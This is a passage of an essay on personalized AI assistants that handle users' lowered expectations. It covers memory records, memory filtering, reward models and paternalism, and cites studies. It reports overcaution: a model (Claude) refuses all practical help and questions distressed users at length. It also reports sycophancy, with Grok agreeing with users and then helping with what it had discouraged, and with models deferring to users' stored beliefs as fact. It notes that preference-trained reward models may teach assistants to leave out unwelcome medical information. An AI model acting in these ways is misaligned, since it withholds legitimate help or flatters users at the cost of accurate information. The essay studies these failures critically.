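Lee uses "adaptive capitulation" for cases where a model combines the two by agreeing that the world treats the user unfairly, then using that unfairness to justify detailed help with what it has just discouraged. For instance, Grok told the lonely user that their worth didn't depend on a relationship, then recommended dating apps and places to meet famous people.

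This study does not test lowered expectations. Its users are distressed and want more status, whereas the woman and the student may be asking for too little. The models also had no memory or profile of the user. The 900 sessions covered only nine combinations of model and script, and Lee used a setting that makes a model's answers to the same prompt very similar. The second measure counts sensible help as a failure, so a model that offered ordinary advice on diet scored badly.

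Lee doesn't treat Claude's zero as a success either, because refusing all practical help means assuming the user's goal is illegitimate. Claude also averaged four questions per reply to the user who wanted a designer bag, and sometimes asked seven, which could feel like an interrogation to someone who has had a terrible day.

Still, an assistant could easily treat the woman in a similar way. It might write, "It's infuriating that people expect women to put up with this. Here's a schedule that keeps your bad days free." The first sentence sounds supportive, but the assistant hasn't told her that the pain could be treated.

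Lee proposes adding the smallest cue that leaves open another explanation of the distress without disputing the user's goal. Nobody has yet tested whether such a cue changes how users think. For the woman, one sentence about treatment would serve a similar purpose, though it would correct a belief about her body rather than about the source of her self-worth.

### What the assistant should save

The assistant won't keep replying well if its memory stores only the lowered expectation. A better record of the conversation about the work trip would separately list what she reported, what she wanted, any medical findings and what the assistant told her.

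| Kind of entry | What the assistant could save |
|---|---|
| Report, March 3 | "Said she spends two days a month in bed with period pain and that this is normal for her." |
| Preference | "Wants no meetings on those days." |
| Medical fact | "Cause of the pain unknown. No diagnosis mentioned." |
| Advice given, March 3 | "Told her this is a reason to see a doctor. She said she might go after the trip." |

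When asked about the job with long shifts, a model with these entries could see that her pain has no known cause and that she once considered an appointment. The date matters because she may have seen a doctor since March. The same approach works for the other users. The entry "Asked for the cheapest nearby college, reason not given" is safer than "wants to stay local". If the depressed user refuses something, the entry should include the date and what they said about their mood, so that the assistant asks again before relying on the refusal.

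Letting users inspect their records would help too. Gârbacea thinks users should be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, override particular preferences and reset the whole profile. The wheelchair user could then change "avoids talking about disability" to "doesn't want suggestions about cures". But the woman could read "normal for her" and see nothing to correct. Checking entries also takes effort, and Kirk and colleagues warn that minority groups may have to do more of this work if the defaults don't suit them. An assistant could reduce the effort by asking about an entry when it is about to matter, for example, "In March you said you might see a doctor about the pain. Did you?"

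Filtering out unsuitable memories can also remove helpful ones. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that gives the model only memories whose wording is similar enough to the question. As the required similarity rose from 0% to 60%, the rate at which models wrongly deferred to a user's stored beliefs fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate at which they failed to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. The researchers had searched for test cases likely to cause failures, so these figures overstate how often models fail in everyday use, but Hu and colleagues found the same trade-off.

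They also had a second language model choose which memories to pass on. This reduced the rate at which irrelevant memories affected answers from 50% to 31%, but left deference to users' beliefs almost unchanged. That makes sense if the problem is how a model interprets a memory. The woman's pain is relevant to her trip, so a good filter would pass on the memory, and the model could still treat her belief as a medical fact.

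Instructions about how to interpret memories may therefore be more useful here. One of the best prompts in the same research instructed models to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's beliefs or preferences as factual truth. It balanced safety and usefulness better than a prompt to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary. Pulipaka and colleagues also suggest penalizing inappropriate uses of memory during training.

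*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one way to train for this. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with their personal memories and one without. Quality checks left 821 judgments from 87 people. When the model had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%, and otherwise had no preference. When the model was instructed to use personal details wherever possible, they preferred the answer with memories 34.6% of the time and the one without 49.3%.

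The researchers then built a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train an assistant to give better ones. It correctly predicted people's clear preferences 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model not trained on the task. An assistant trained this way might learn not to mention the woman's pain when she asks for a cake recipe.

It might also learn not to mention treatment, because the reward model is trained on what people prefer to read, and the woman might well prefer a clean itinerary to one with a remark about doctors. Preferences about answers can be unstable too. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they chose the same answer only 68% of the time. Developers could use such a model to discourage irrelevant personal details, but they would need another standard for deciding when to include unwelcome information, which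 for the woman could be the World Health Organization's threshold for period pain.

### Paternalism, nagging and stereotyping

Adding a true sentence to a completed task leaves the woman as free as before and better informed. Some people will still object that an assistant has no business commenting on a life its user is happy with, but this objection is strongest when the assistant interferes with the choice itself, for example by delaying the trip until she sees a doctor. The assistant can also be paternalistic in what it leaves out. If it described a treatment's benefits but not its side effects because it wanted her to accept, it would be steering her, even if every sentence was true.

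The wheelchair user's request rules out even accurate information about cures. The woman has made no such request, and an assistant that treated her silence as a refusal would also be choosing for her.

The charge of nagging is easier to answer, because an assistant can keep track of what it has said. If it records the woman's informed refusal and her reasons, it can leave the subject alone until something relevant changes. It also needs a stronger reason to send her an unprompted message about her pain than to add a sentence when she is already discussing it.

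Even a single remark may strongly influence her if the assistant seems to know her well. Lang warns that users may accept an adviser's false claims about them because it appears to know more than they do, and may then come to fit those claims. The assistant should therefore say what pain like hers can mean, and avoid telling her she has learned to expect too little. She can check a claim about treatment with a doctor, but a claim about her psychology is much harder to check, and the assistant has little evidence for it.

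Stereotyping is the most serious of the three charges, because an assistant may suspect a lowered expectation only when the user is poor, disabled or ill. Kirk and colleagues warn that personalized models may sort people into categories without their consent, especially when they infer traits instead of asking. The best protection is to respond to what someone has said or done. If a woman says she spends two days in bed each month, the assistant has a reason to mention treatment whatever her income or education, but her postcode doesn't give it one.

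For the student, the assistant could mention grants to everyone who asks about college costs. Some richer students would read a sentence they don't need, but that is better than guessing who is poor. The assistant would still need to know the student's finances to estimate the size of a grant, and it could ask about them then and explain why.
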